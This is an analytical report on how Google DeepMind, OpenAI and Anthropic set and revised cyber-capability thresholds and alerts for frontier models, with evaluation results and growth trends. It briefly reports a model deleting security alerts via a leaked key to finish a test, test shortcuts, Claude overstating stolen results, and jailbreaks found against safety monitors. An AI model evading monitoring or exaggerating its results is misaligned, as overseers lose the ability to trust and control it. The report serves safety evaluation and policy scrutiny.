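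Whether the new bar is higher or lower depends on the part of the definition. The new baseline lowers it. Suppose an attack cost $1.5 million before generative AI and $1 million with 2024 tools, and a new model cuts the cost to $100,000. Under version 2.0, the model counts as saving $900,000. Under version 3.0, it counts as saving $1.4 million, because the earlier $500,000 saving is included.

The change from cost to harm could add some cases to the level and remove others, since cheaper attacks do more harm only if they lead to more attacks or worse ones. If cutting the cost of one kind of attack tenfold leads to one additional attack every ten years, and each does $500 million of damage, the additional expected harm is $50 million a year. If halving the cost of another kind leads to two additional attacks a year with the same damage, the additional expected harm is $1 billion a year. Version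 2.0 covers the tenfold reduction but not the halving. Version 3.0 could cover the halving but not the tenfold reduction, depending on how much harm counts as "severe", for which Google gives no figure.

Removing Cyber Autonomy Level 1 makes a CCL harder to reach. Under version 2.0, a model reached a CCL if it could cheaply automate whole attacks on weakly defended organisations. Now the same model reaches one only through its help with high-impact attacks. Thousands of small automated break-ins could together do severe harm, but it is unclear whether Google would count them. A related problem, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as unsolved, is how to weigh help that makes many novices more dangerous against help that enables one attacker to carry out a very large attack.

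Google did not explain in the new framework why it dropped the autonomy level, but there is a reasonable case for dropping it. Google had already noted in version 2.0 that people with limited expertise can carry out such attacks without AI, and that defences might improve as models do. The change did move Google away from common practice. The Frontier Model Forum found in February 2026 that most of its members' frameworks had a threshold for attacks that need little or no human involvement, and described a general consensus that full automation calls for additional safeguards.

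So the old and new levels are not comparable. As I read the wording, a model could reach either one without reaching the other. Google replaced a stated factor, which outsiders could at least try to check, with an estimate of harm that depends on its own experts.

### Gemini 3 Pro on the old benchmark

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind retired its older cyber tests, including the suite it had used for the autonomy level, because they added little to the key skills benchmark. It focused on the 12 hard challenges in version 1. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models.

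On two of the 11 challenges it solved, the model found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records, judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and thought the model could probably have solved them the intended way. They counted both, which is the cautious choice for a warning system. Without them the total is nine, which is still a large improvement.

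Some of the improvement may have come from better testing. Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps in each attempt than the 40 Google had allowed earlier models. It was also the only model with tools for searching the web, reading long files and running Python on Windows machines. But it had fewer attempts at each challenge than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra attempts do not explain its improvement over that model.

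Google DeepMind says it cares more about measuring its newest models accurately than about keeping conditions constant, which is the right priority for a warning system. But rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new tools, on just 12 challenges, would have shown how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the test. A developer needs to know this to estimate how fast its models are improving, and therefore how long the margin will last.

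With only one hard challenge left unsolved, version 1 could register hardly any further progress.

### Why a score of zero reassured Google

Google had expected the benchmark to become too easy and had commissioned harder challenges from the same outside firm. Version 2 has 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, which cover all seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues had chosen as typical. In results that Google DeepMind called preliminary, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. The company took this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

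The inference is somewhat persuasive, because a high-impact attack consists of many steps that depend on each other. If a model can do individual steps but cannot connect them, a skilled person still has to plan the attack, interpret the result of each step and choose the next one. Attackers therefore still need much of the same expertise as before. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had more trouble with hard ones. Google's security team considered this consistent with its own results.

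But Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns how much a model helps an attacker, and a model can help a great deal without completing an attack alone. Google DeepMind says in the same report that AI could make sophisticated attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the key skills. Version 1 tests those skills one at a time, and Gemini 3 Pro had just solved almost all of its hardest challenges. Version 2 is closer to a test of autonomy, which Google had dropped as a separate level two months earlier. Failing version 2 is good evidence that the model could not replace an attacker, but weaker evidence that it could not make one much more productive.

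Success rates on version 1 would help settle this, because a model that solves a challenge once in 75 attempts saves an attacker less work than one that solves it nearly every time. Google published only the number of challenges solved.

Gemini 3 Pro's zero on the version 2 challenges is some evidence of how well it handles individual stages. Suppose every challenge has four stages, Google made 75 attempts at each of the 13 challenges, and all attempts were independent. A model that passes each stage 30% of the time would complete 0.8% of its attempts, and the chance of no success at all would be less than one in 2,000. At 20% per stage, it would complete only 0.16% of attempts, and the chance of no success would rise to about 21%. On these assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro was probably not even moderately good at every stage.

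However, a model that always passes three stages but never passes the fourth would also score zero. An attacker who could do the fourth stage by hand would get most of the benefit of a fully capable model. A single improvement to such a model, such as better handling of long records, could raise its score from zero to high with little warning.

The test also has only 13 challenges. If they are a random sample of realistic attacks, a score of zero is statistically compatible with a model that could complete up to about one in five such attacks. Long attacks can need many tokens, and Google did not publish the token limit for version 2, so some attempts may have ended too early.

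Reporting the furthest stage that Gemini 3 Pro reached on each challenge would have answered much of this. Google DeepMind said it hoped to report more details of the benchmark later.

### Which alert did Gemini 3 Pro cross?

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind describes the alert in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Near the start, it writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold and that one "continues to be met" under the updated framework. Later, it writes that solving 11 of the 12 hard challenges "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold". But Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the alert in March 2025 after solving only four hard challenges, and it had solved six by June.

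The wording may be loose and mean only that Gemini 3 Pro, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, was above the existing alert threshold. Or Google may have raised the threshold when it revised the framework, to somewhere between seven and 11 hard challenges, so that Gemini 3 Pro crossed it but Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have. Google does not state which is right in the report or in versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework.

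If Google raised the threshold, and the trigger is a count of hard challenges, the warning now comes at least three challenges later. The margin would shrink by the same amount unless the CCL also moved up. The framework allowed Google to make such a change, but readers of the report cannot tell whether it did. The blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 3* that the report repeatedly withholds key information or makes it hard to understand, although he did not think the model posed a frontier safety problem.

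### An alert that stayed on

Google DeepMind published *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next version, in February 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that publishes analyses of AI companies' documents, Google did additional cyber testing because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. In a passage ConductAtlas quotes from the card, Google reports the same outcome for the new model, which had reached the alert threshold but "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for ...".

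By then, Google's models had been above the alert threshold for about 11 months without, in Google's judgment, reaching the CCL. On its face, this suggests the 2025 margin was large enough, since the earlier worked example allowed nine months for the next test and the work on safeguards. If a model can solve 11 of 12 hard challenges and still be below the CCL, then a trigger of four or fewer was well below it, as Google had claimed.

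The record is less convincing because the September definition may have moved the CCL further away. The 11 months support the original margin only if Google had been too pessimistic in June 2025 about the distance to the CCL.

Since every new flagship model now set off the alert, Google could have added another based on version 2 of the benchmark, triggered, for example, when a model first completes a whole attack or regularly reaches the last stage. This would have given Google an alert near the level of capability its models had reached.

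Because of the original alert, Google kept its safeguards on. For Gemini 3 Pro, these included filtering users' requests and training the model to refuse harmful ones. The model may discuss known public exploits and defensive techniques, but should not give concrete help with an attack. Google DeepMind judged that the safeguards substantially reduced the risk. It had internal and external teams try to get around them, but did not publish success rates. If the safeguards were good enough for a model at the CCL, Google no longer needed the remaining margin to give it time to build them.

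### What version 3.1 changed

The glossary in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs. The Gemini 2.5 report of June 2025 had placed them "significantly below". Both can be true, because the first phrase is about time and the second is about capability. When models improve quickly, they may cross a large capability gap in a short time. That would still be worrying, because developers and defenders need time. The list of changes in version 3.1 mentions the new glossary but no change to the alert thresholds, so the difference may only be one of wording.

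Version 3.1 also changed what Google may do after an alert. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model was still "quite distant" from the CCL, the response plan could add further tests to show when stronger safeguards were due. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced that example with the option of updating the alert threshold. This fits poorly with the glossary, because if an alert threshold is only marginally earlier than the CCL, a model that has crossed it can hardly be distant from the CCL.

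Google could still test more often or adjust the alert, but the new rule required full assessments of later versions of a model in fewer cases. Under version 3.0, meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to require one. Under version 3.1, Google must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk. This saves work on harmless updates, but if Google's first impression of an update is wrong, more time can pass between full assessments, and the margin has to cover that time.

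Other changes made the framework stricter. Google DeepMind's testers should now try to match inference computing budgets as well as scaffolds, which AISI's experiments suggest could matter more than any other change to the tests. The company also raised its recommended security for models at the cyber CCL from RAND's Security Level 2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Measures may include background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

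The new tracked capability levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. frontierrisk praised the idea as a way to manage risks before they become severe, but thought Google could justify its choice of levels better. Cyber is an obvious omission, because it was the only misuse risk for which Gemini 3 Pro was above an alert threshold, and the old autonomy level would have made a natural tracked level. Google said it might add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

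### From a hold at the alert to a review at the CCL

Google's duties after an alert have weakened since 2024. Under version 1.0, Google "would" hold deployment or development, or add protocols, if safeguards were not ready when an alert was triggered. Under version 2.0, the response plan "may" involve a hold if the available safeguards are not good enough. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not include that sentence.

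For a model at the cyber CCL, Google DeepMind still requires an accepted safety case before external release, which could delay the release. It may also have to hold back further development if it judges the security of the model's weights inadequate. At the alert threshold, Google now commits to assessing the model more closely and making a plan, and the framework no longer mentions stopping.

Dropping the explicit option to slow down can be defended. Version 1.0 always gave Google an alternative to a hold, and pausing at every alert would be excessive if safeguards are already in place, as they were for Gemini 3 Pro. But the change matters when safeguards are late. An early warning is useful mainly because it leaves time to act, and slowing down was the only response that could create more time.

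Version 3.0 also gave Google more room in deciding whether to release a model at the CCL. In its safety case, Google may consider that another company's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, so releasing its own adds little risk. A model can therefore reach the CCL based on how much it helps attackers compared with having no generative AI, and still be acceptable to release because they can get similar help elsewhere.

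### The charge of moving thresholds

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, cites Google's revision of its framework before the release of Gemini 3 Pro as an example of "moving goalposts". It argues that voluntary frameworks are part of companies' commercial governance, and that companies can reinterpret them when they conflict with strategic or financial aims.

The timing supports the charge somewhat, but the dates alone are poor evidence of motive. Google changed the definition about three months after warning that a model might soon meet it, and about two months before releasing a much more capable model. But it rewrote several other parts of the framework at the same time and had promised regular revisions from the start.

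Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to concentrate its strictest measures on the most serious dangers. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind added that its methods now assess expected real-world harm more directly, whereas they had mainly looked at capability in isolation. Google had already described its CCLs as conservative in version 2.0 of the framework, and said it was not clear how far they would translate into real harm.

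That is a good reason to revise a definition, because safeguards can hinder legitimate users, including defenders, and a tenfold saving for attackers is only a proxy for the damage they do. But if the old levels were conservative, correcting them would tend to raise them, which is what the critics allege.

The effect of the recalibration is clearest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold in this domain, though Google later concluded that it had not reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting. Yet Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold under the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

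Google's threshold in that field almost certainly moved up, because a model that was apparently no weaker had stopped triggering the alert. The company did have new evidence, including early results from a laboratory trial of how much AI models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with practical work. It also kept its safeguards as a precaution.

The cyber alert and safeguards stayed in place. The new definition could have changed whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the CCL, which would have required a safety case before general release under either version. Google was well placed to show that the answer was the same under both definitions. According to Google DeepMind, the hard challenges were still meant to estimate how much a model would cut the average cost of a high-impact attack, which is the quantity in the old definition. Publishing that estimate, even as a range, would have shown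 whether Gemini 3 Pro was near a tenfold reduction.

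## 2025 to early 2026: how OpenAI and Anthropic handled models close to a cyber threshold

Google kept a separate warning level below its cyber CCL, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI publicly forecast that its models would soon reach High, and in February 2026 it treated one as High without proof that the model had reached that level. Anthropic still had no formal cyber threshold.

### No warning level below High

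OpenAI's April 2025 framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can do this by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. One of the two ways to reach Critical is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

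In the same revision, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels of 2023 because they had played no part in its work. Meeting one of its indicative thresholds suggests that a model may already have reached High, whereas meeting Google's alert threshold suggests that a later model will soon reach a capability threshold.

For early warning, OpenAI promises that if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, the company will start work on safeguards before it makes a formal finding. No published score or date triggers this work, so outsiders cannot tell when the duty begins. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI explained that it wants large investments in safety and security well under way at High so that they are in place by Critical, but it gave no such reason for its cyber levels.

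*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the cyber High threshold vague and objects to the word "automating", because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The critique also argues against worrying too much, because a developer can withdraw a model it hosts on its own servers, and people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens.

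### Six months of scores

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI found it about as good at hacking as o3, its earlier reasoning model. Without hints, the main reasoning version of GPT-5 solved none of five simulated networks in 30 attempts at each. OpenAI put the whole series below High and did not predict in its account of the cyber tests that High was near. In September, it reported that GPT-5-Codex, a version for programming, was stronger in cyber than its predecessors but also below High.

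Cyber capability rose much faster with the next model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 18 November. It uses a technique called compaction, which condenses the record of earlier work so that the model can continue after its working memory fills up. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges and that the new model scored 76% three months later.

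OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, also covers CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI used it to measure consistency, so it reported the average success rate of single attempts instead of giving the model many chances. The model did well but made too many mistakes to reach OpenAI's High threshold. It also succeeded on six of the eight simulated networks for which OpenAI reported its result.

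OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such findings, concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold. It recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards. It also asked for better elicitation in outside testing and suggested looking for other ways to assess cyber harm. OpenAI expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

On 10 December, OpenAI went further and announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. Axios noted in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI had given a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, and that its next agent, released in July, was rated High.

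The December statement also described High more broadly than the framework did, including models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description would have answered part of the objection about automation, but OpenAI returned to the framework's wording when it assessed its next two models.

GPT-5.2-Codex followed on 18 December. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI again ruled out a High rating because the model lacked consistency, and it repeated its forecast. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI launched as High in cyber. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first to pass the thresholds on all three kinds of test.

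| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Simulated networks at the time | On the 15 networks of February 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27% | Not reported | 0 of 5 | Not reported | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 76% | Below the threshold | 6 of 8 | 9 | Below High, High expected soon |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December | Best to date | 87% | 8 of 11 | 8 | Below High, High expected soon |
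| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | 12 | Treated as High |

The scores in the "at the time" column are a poor guide to progress because OpenAI kept adding harder networks. In December, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed nine of the 11 networks then in use, or 82%. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of 15, on which the older model's rate falls to 60%. A trigger stated as a percentage would therefore have become harder to reach each time the set grew, unless OpenAI adjusted it.

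GPT-5.3-Codex did make progress on networks, though. In one of the new scenarios, the model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functions and then break in. GPT-5.3-Codex did this without help, while earlier models had managed it only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

The model also found weaknesses in the tests. In one network scenario, which tests whether it can evade defences, it set off so many alarms that the environment blocked it from finishing. It then found a key left in a log, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model still failed the scenario.

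### What outside testers saw

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which supplied Google's cyber challenges, also tested each of these OpenAI models, and its November results differed sharply from OpenAI's. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of its six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. Irregular judged the new model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker, and saw no sign that it could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

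The likely reason is that Irregular did not have enough time to make full use of compaction, as OpenAI acknowledged. A month later, Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex with compaction switched on and up to 1,000 steps per challenge. The model's success rate was 79% in simulated network attacks, compared with 37% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 80% in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 41%, even though Irregular had left out the easy challenges this time. Some of the gain may have come from the model itself, but GPT-5.2-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own networks, so much of the gain probably came from elicitation.

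This matters for any policy that depends on ruling out a threshold. If OpenAI had relied on the outside results in November, it would have seen no progress since August and had little reason to forecast that the High threshold was close.

Irregular's results were still mixed in February. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test of planning and carrying out multistage attacks. Irregular's own account, *Model Evaluation*, described High as a "conservative deployment posture" that early warning scores may trigger. Google had seen the same pattern in Gemini 3 Pro and classified that model as below its formal threshold, while OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as above its own.

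### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. But it could not rule this out, because the model had met all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds" (apparently another name for indicative thresholds). The company considers success on all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, because capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks lack active defenders.

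Under precautionary designation, a developer adds the full safeguards early instead of relying on a measured margin below the threshold. The developer doesn't have to know exactly where High lies, which neither OpenAI nor Google has managed to establish. Doubts about elicitation and test error also favour caution, because they make it harder to rule out that a model has reached High. Designation leads to a stronger response than Google's alert threshold, where the framework requires only a closer assessment and a plan.

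But the decision still depends on measurement, because canary scores determine when OpenAI begins to doubt that a model is below High. If a model at High would score well above those levels, there is a margin between the canaries and the threshold, though OpenAI has not published the scores at either end.

OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough on CVE-Bench at 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex consistent enough at 90%. If the canary's trigger was the average score and did not change, it was somewhere between the two. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 runs, which could be chance. The improvement from eight to 12 of the 15 networks is better evidence of a real change between December and February.

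Requiring a model to pass all three tests also delays the trigger. Under the framework, either automated operations or automated discovery of flaws is enough for High, yet a model that was superb at finding flaws but poor at crossing networks would not trigger the canaries. OpenAI defends the requirement by saying it analysed past incidents that caused severe harm by either route, and each had required skill at discovering flaws, automating an attack and operating consistently. That is a fair account of what an attack needs, but, as with Google's multi-stage tests, a skilled attacker could supply whatever the model lacks.

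Precautionary designation is also a weak substitute for a margin because it gives the developer no extra time to build safeguards. The developer makes the decision when a model is about to launch, so the safeguards must already exist or the launch must wait. OpenAI had them ready because it had forecast the crossing 11 weeks earlier, and it described them as the product of months of work. The forecast did what Google's alert threshold was meant to do. Eleven weeks is slightly less than the three months that the earlier worked example allowed for building safeguards, but it was enough for OpenAI, which had begun some of the work with GPT-5-Codex.

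OpenAI deserves credit for making that forecast publicly and repeatedly before the predicted event happened. But the forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because OpenAI also sets the scores and decides the designation.

There was no comparable public warning for Critical, the more dangerous level. High is the only level below it. If a model reached Critical, the framework would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the first general-purpose model with the High safeguards was GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026. By August, OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra.

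### What the designation required

Before releasing a model at High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and stronger security for the model's weights. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests and added an automated monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checks them for dangerous requests or answers. OpenAI also tracks suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them.

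Ordinary users could use most of the model's abilities if they logged in. Those who often did high-risk work, such as testing a company's defences, had to verify their identity under the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* says that monitors send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and that the company expected this to affect a very small share of use.

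A mistaken designation mainly harms defenders. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 89% of the dangerous answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. That share should be higher in normal use, but security professionals still have more reason than most users to expect false alarms, because legitimate testing looks much like an attack.

The protection was also incomplete. Testers hired to get around the monitor spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (methods that work on every harmful request in a set) and found six, or about one every 230 hours. The UK's AISI found one in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 78% of requests with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI did not see its testers' jailbreaks as a reason to delay the launch. It argued that new ones would be hard to discover, that account monitoring would catch many of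 the people who used them, and that it could fix known gaps quickly.

OpenAI was less cautious about its own use of the model. For models rated High in cyber, the framework requires protection against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, before any large-scale internal deployment. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

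The framework gives that reading some support, because it describes the internal risk as arising "in conjunction with" such autonomy. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews activity only after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. OpenAI applied safeguards to the customer release because it was unsure about the model's cyber ability, but it went without the internal safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy, which it could not measure well. If it had applied its precautionary rule to internal use as well, it would have needed the internal safeguards too.

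### Anthropic tracked cyber without a threshold

Anthropic had also applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. Its safeguards against misuse narrowly targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic could not do the same for cyber, because through 2025 its Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations only for assessment. Its stated concerns included new chains of exploits for unknown flaws, complex malware and extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. It also planned to consider giving different users different levels of access, but no test result obliged it to do so.

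This arrangement let Anthropic respond to new evidence without first arguing about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it avoided the false comfort that a badly chosen threshold may give. But outsiders had no commitment to hold the company to, however high its models scored.

Anthropic's models improved quickly on cyber tests. Given ten attempts at each challenge in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved about 36% in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 76% in September. In February 2026, on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of Cybench with 30 attempts and about two-thirds of CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated its cyber tests and that it could no longer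 use them to track progress.

Anthropic had other evidence that Opus 4.6 was useful for real work. Its researchers had used the model to find and validate more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, which maintainers can now repair. That work is close to the automated discovery of flaws, one of the two abilities in OpenAI's definition of High. The result doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 could also exploit such flaws reliably.

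When a test was nearly saturated, Google added a harder one and OpenAI treated its model as High. Anthropic acknowledged the problem more openly than either, but its policy did not specify a response.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic had already announced in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. The attackers broke in in a small number of cases.

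The attackers built a system that split each attack into small tasks, and they told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude scouted the targets, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The company also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

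Security researchers had good reasons to be sceptical. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders need to recognise the attack and check the report's account, and that existing tools could detect the standard methods the attackers used. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic did not explain how it had arrived at 80% to 90%, and it had to correct an early claim about how many requests the attackers made per second. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, so it may benefit if people believe such defence is urgently needed.

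The critics' objections are strongest against the claim that the agent acted almost autonomously. They are much weaker as evidence that the misuse did not happen, and Anthropic had account records that outsiders lacked. The report and the objections are both consistent with a more modest version, in which skilled people used an unreliable agent to speed up routine work.

Even this version bears on where a threshold should be. Google's earlier definition required a tenfold cut in the cost of a high-impact attack. If an AI does 80% to 90% of the work, human labour would cost five to ten times less. The top of that range would just reach Google's old level, but only if labour were the whole cost, the AI's work were free and the attacks succeeded as often as before. The attackers also had to build their system and check Claude's false claims, so the true saving was probably smaller.

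OpenAI's High threshold is harder to apply to this campaign. People still made the important decisions, so the campaign was not fully automated, but an agent that works on about 30 targets may well remove a bottleneck to scaling. A model that invents passwords would probably have failed the canary tests on consistency, but a human team could discard its bad results and keep the good ones.

Harm can occur before a model reaches a formal capability level, and in this campaign it probably did. That harm was far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's levels are meant to prevent, so the campaign alone doesn't prove that any developer had set its threshold too high. But it is a reason not to treat human involvement or a model's occasional mistakes as strong evidence of safety.

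The case also partly supports the view that developers will notice misuse on their own servers before it grows. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified during an investigation of about ten days and notified affected organisations, but the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

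## 2025 to 2026: the speed of coding and cyber agents compared with the margins

A safety margin lasts only until models improve enough to cross it. In 2023, companies had to estimate how long that would take from the growth in training compute. By 2026, several groups had measured the growth of cyber skill more directly, and most found that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every five or six months. At that pace, a margin designed for slower progress can run out before the next scheduled test.

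### From task times to a doubling time

Most of these measurements use the time horizon, the measure behind AISI's token-budget results. METR introduced it, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR times engineers on each task, typically over about four separate attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid times and used an expert's value instead. Models then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

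METR's statisticians next fit a curve for each model. If p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α represents the model's ability and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = α/β. At p = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the difference at about two doublings, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

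The doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the horizons of leading models, plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months, and a margin of a factor of M lasts d × log₂(M) months. Release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line.

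The same multiple can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold margin could be thin in one range and wide in another. Their result concerns software tasks and may not hold for hacking.

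### METR's software series

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) published a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for growth since 2023 and 89 days for growth since 2024. The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and five hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

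These figures depend heavily on the tasks. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The long tasks are the weakest part of the set, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from just under three hours to just over 12. At the fastest of these rates, growing from the bottom of that range to the top would take about six months.

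The series then reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It last added a model, Claude Mythos, in May 2026, and a developer can't use the series to tell whether growth sped up or slowed down after that.

### AISI's cyber series

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) applied METR's method to self-contained hacking tasks, such as taking a program apart to find a flaw or breaking into a website. Researchers timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

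In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. Three months later, it put the doubling time since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, at 4.7 months. This estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend on one unusual result.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure exactly how far above the lines they were, because they had nearly saturated its tasks. Only six of those tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

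AISI also tested the models on two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten and was the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

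With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. The success on "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to chance, and AISI concluded that later versions of a model can change estimates of frontier capability without a new release. This matters for policies such as Google's, where staff judge whether an update needs a full assessment.

### Other cyber studies

AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is close to what others have found. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five public sets of hacking tasks and estimated a doubling time of about five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. Peters called this a rough research note, and it gave each model only one attempt per task. Peters also later agreed that taking human times from a hacking competition might have made the horizons too short.

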